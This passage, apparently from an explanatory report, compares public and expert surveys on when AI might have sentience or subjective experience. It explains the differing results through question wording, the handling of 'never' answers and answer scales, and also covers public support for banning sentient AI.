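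The choice of term probably doesn't explain the gap. Anthis and colleagues use "sentience" for the capacity for positive and negative experiences, which is close to what Dreksler and colleagues call valenced experience. Only 28% of the public in the 2024 survey thought AI would more likely than not have valenced experience by 2034. If the term were the cause, the forecasts for sentient AI should have been later, but they were earlier.

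The form of the question is a better explanation. A forecast of "five years" has no probability attached, so one person may mean that sentient AI is likely by then and another only that it is possible. The public's median year for a 10% chance was 2030, close to 2028. If many of the people who said "five years" meant that sentient AI was a real possibility by then, rather than likely, the surveys' results would nearly match.

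A median year also depends on how the calculation handles people who say AI will never have subjective experience. Suppose 25 out of 100 respondents say "never". Counting them as later than everyone else puts the median between the 50th and 51st earliest answers. Leaving them out makes the median the 38th earliest answer, which could be many years sooner.

Still, the forecasting questions can't fully explain the difference, because the surveys also differ on policy. Anthis and colleagues found that 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. In the 2024 survey, 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. The word "sentient" may sound more alarming than "subjective experience", or the online panels may have attracted different people.

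However, Lucius Caviola, who co-wrote the 2024 survey, said in PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?* that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible in principle. If the other 77% all thought it impossible, they should have answered 0% for 2100 in the survey, but about three quarters of the public answered 24% or more.

Part of this gap may come from the word "consciousness". When Dreksler and colleagues asked the public what consciousness requires, 88% chose self-awareness and 61% chose emotions, while only 51% chose subjective experience. Someone who thinks consciousness requires emotions, and that AI will never have them, will reject AI consciousness but may still accept that AI could have subjective experience. This can't easily explain the whole gap, since even for emotions, only 52% of the public said AI would never have them.

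The answer options could explain the rest. The 23% who think AI consciousness is possible may exclude people who are unsure as well as those who say no. On a scale from 0 to 100, unsure people have to choose a number and will often choose one near the middle. People who would say no may also choose a number above zero, as the AI researchers' answers about suffering suggest. Asking about dates may raise the numbers further, because it invites people to think about when something will happen rather than whether it can.
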